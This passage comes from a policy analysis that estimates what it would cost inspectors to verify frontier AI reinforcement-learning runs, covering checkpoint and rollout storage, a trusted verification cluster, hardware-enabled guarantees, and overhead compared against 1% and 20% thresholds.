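Saving a checkpoint can also interrupt training. If 10,000 GPUs ran the base case, each step would last 12 minutes. A ten-second pause at every step would waste 1.4% of the machine time, which is more than regenerating 59 steps would take. Developers can avoid most of the pause by copying the weights elsewhere in memory and writing them to disk while training continues.

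Text takes up much less space. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* suggests that a single attempt at the hardest current tasks may run to more than a million tokens. If each of the 20.5 million rollouts in the base case were a million tokens long, at four bytes per token, they would take up 82 terabytes, about as much as six checkpoints. Storing them would cost about $1,600 a month, or roughly 0.01% of the run's cost. Baker and colleagues similarly estimate that storing the data from AI use costs on the order of 0.01% as much as processing it, or less. Adding TOPLOC fingerprints would roughly triple the space needed.

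### A trusted cluster

The hourly prices above apply only if the verifier can rent time on a suitable cluster. Somebody may have to build one that both sides trust and that is large enough to hold the model.

Replaying an update requires holding the weights, optimiser state and gradients in memory at once. For the trillion-parameter model, that is about 16 terabytes, or the full memory of 200 80-gigabyte H100s. Activations need more memory, so suppose the cluster has 512 GPUs. At $30,000 per H100, the price Baker and colleagues use, the chips would cost $15.4 million before networking, power, buildings or guards. That is as much as the whole base-case run costs at $1.50 per GPU-hour. A cluster that only tested rollouts could be much smaller, because the weights alone would fit on 25 H100s.

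| Check, at a rollout share of 67% | GPU-hours | Time on 512 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 59 of 5,000 steps, forward pass | 39,000 | 3 days |
| 299 of 5,000 steps, forward pass | 199,000 | 16 days |
| 299 of 5,000 steps, full regeneration | 598,000 | 49 days |
| 225 of 500 steps, forward pass | 1.5 million | 122 days |

One cluster could therefore serve many inspections. If it lasted four years and handled ten inspections a year, the chips would cost $384,000 per inspection, or 1.3 to 2.6% of the base-case run. This cost replaces the hourly price of the verifier's GPU time. It is several times the $59,000 to $118,000 it would cost to rent GPUs for 59 forward-pass checks, because the cluster would be idle for most of the year.

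The cluster's share of the cost falls as runs grow. If a run used 100 million GPU-hours to train a model of the same size, the cluster would cost 0.13 to 0.26% as much as the run. Ten inspections a year with 59 forward-pass checks each would keep the cluster busy for about 320 days. A larger model would need a larger cluster.

Trust may be harder to arrange than funding. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and guard the chips while the developer controls what leaves the building. They also suggest reproducing only single units, or pods, of the developer's hardware to limit the cost. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and lists it among the projects that have to start early. Scher and Thiergart think physical access to data centres can often substitute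 for technical methods that aren't ready.

Shavit suggests that the trusted cluster could be smaller if the developer answered the verifier's questions by recomputing parts of the run in its own data centre, for instance by producing extra checkpoints between two existing ones. The cluster would then confirm only some properties of the answers and would not have to support large-scale training. This depends on finding questions that a developer who had forged the transcript could not answer.

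Security hardware on the training chips could remove the need for most re-runs. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that can observe the chip's data and instructions and sign claims about the chip's work, including the training techniques used. Developers would pay for this hardware on every chip, whether or not an inspector examined a run. Petrie and colleagues expect some version to be feasible but say early ones may have to compromise on security.

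### Comparing the totals with 1% and 20%

Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1% per dollar of training compute much more easily than 20%. With rented GPU time, 59 forward-pass checks of the 5,000-step run cost about 0.3–0.7% as much as the run itself, including a month of storage and sandboxes at the lower estimate. A dedicated cluster that handles ten inspections a year raises the total to 1.4–2.8%. For the run of 100 million GPU-hours, that total falls to about 0.2–0.3%, because the cluster and storage cost the same in dollars while the run costs ten times as much.

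Checking 299 steps on the dedicated cluster costs 2 to 4%. Most of the increase comes from storage, since the cluster has enough spare time for the extra checks. The totals approach or exceed 20% only when the developer has to slow down the whole run to make exact replay possible, or when the inspector has to catch a few false steps in a short run.

These percentages refer to the RL stage alone, while Shavit's refer to all training compute. If RL took as small a share as it did for R1-Zero, a 15% overhead on the RL stage would add only 0.5% to total training compute. If RL took half of the compute, the same overhead would add 7.5%. For a developer like Cursor, whose post-training reportedly took more compute than pretraining, a compute-heavy RL inspection would add almost as large a percentage to total compute as to the RL stage.

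Inspectors could get better inputs for this estimate before any agreement exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates compute and says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. Such evaluators could supply the three figures the estimate needs: the number of RL steps, the GPU-hours per step and the share of compute used for rollouts. None of these figures would reveal the model's weights or training data.

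Shavit cites the history of arms control as evidence that the strictest verification may make countries less likely to comply, and recommends less expensive tests that can trigger a closer inspection. For RL, that favours routine forward-pass checks, with full regeneration only for steps that fail them. If a verifier made 299 forward-pass checks in the base case, regenerating the ten most suspicious steps would add only 0.2% to the run's compute. The developer would need to make those steps reproducible for an exact match, but without that the verifier could still compare the lengths and rewards of the new rollouts with those of the recorded ones.
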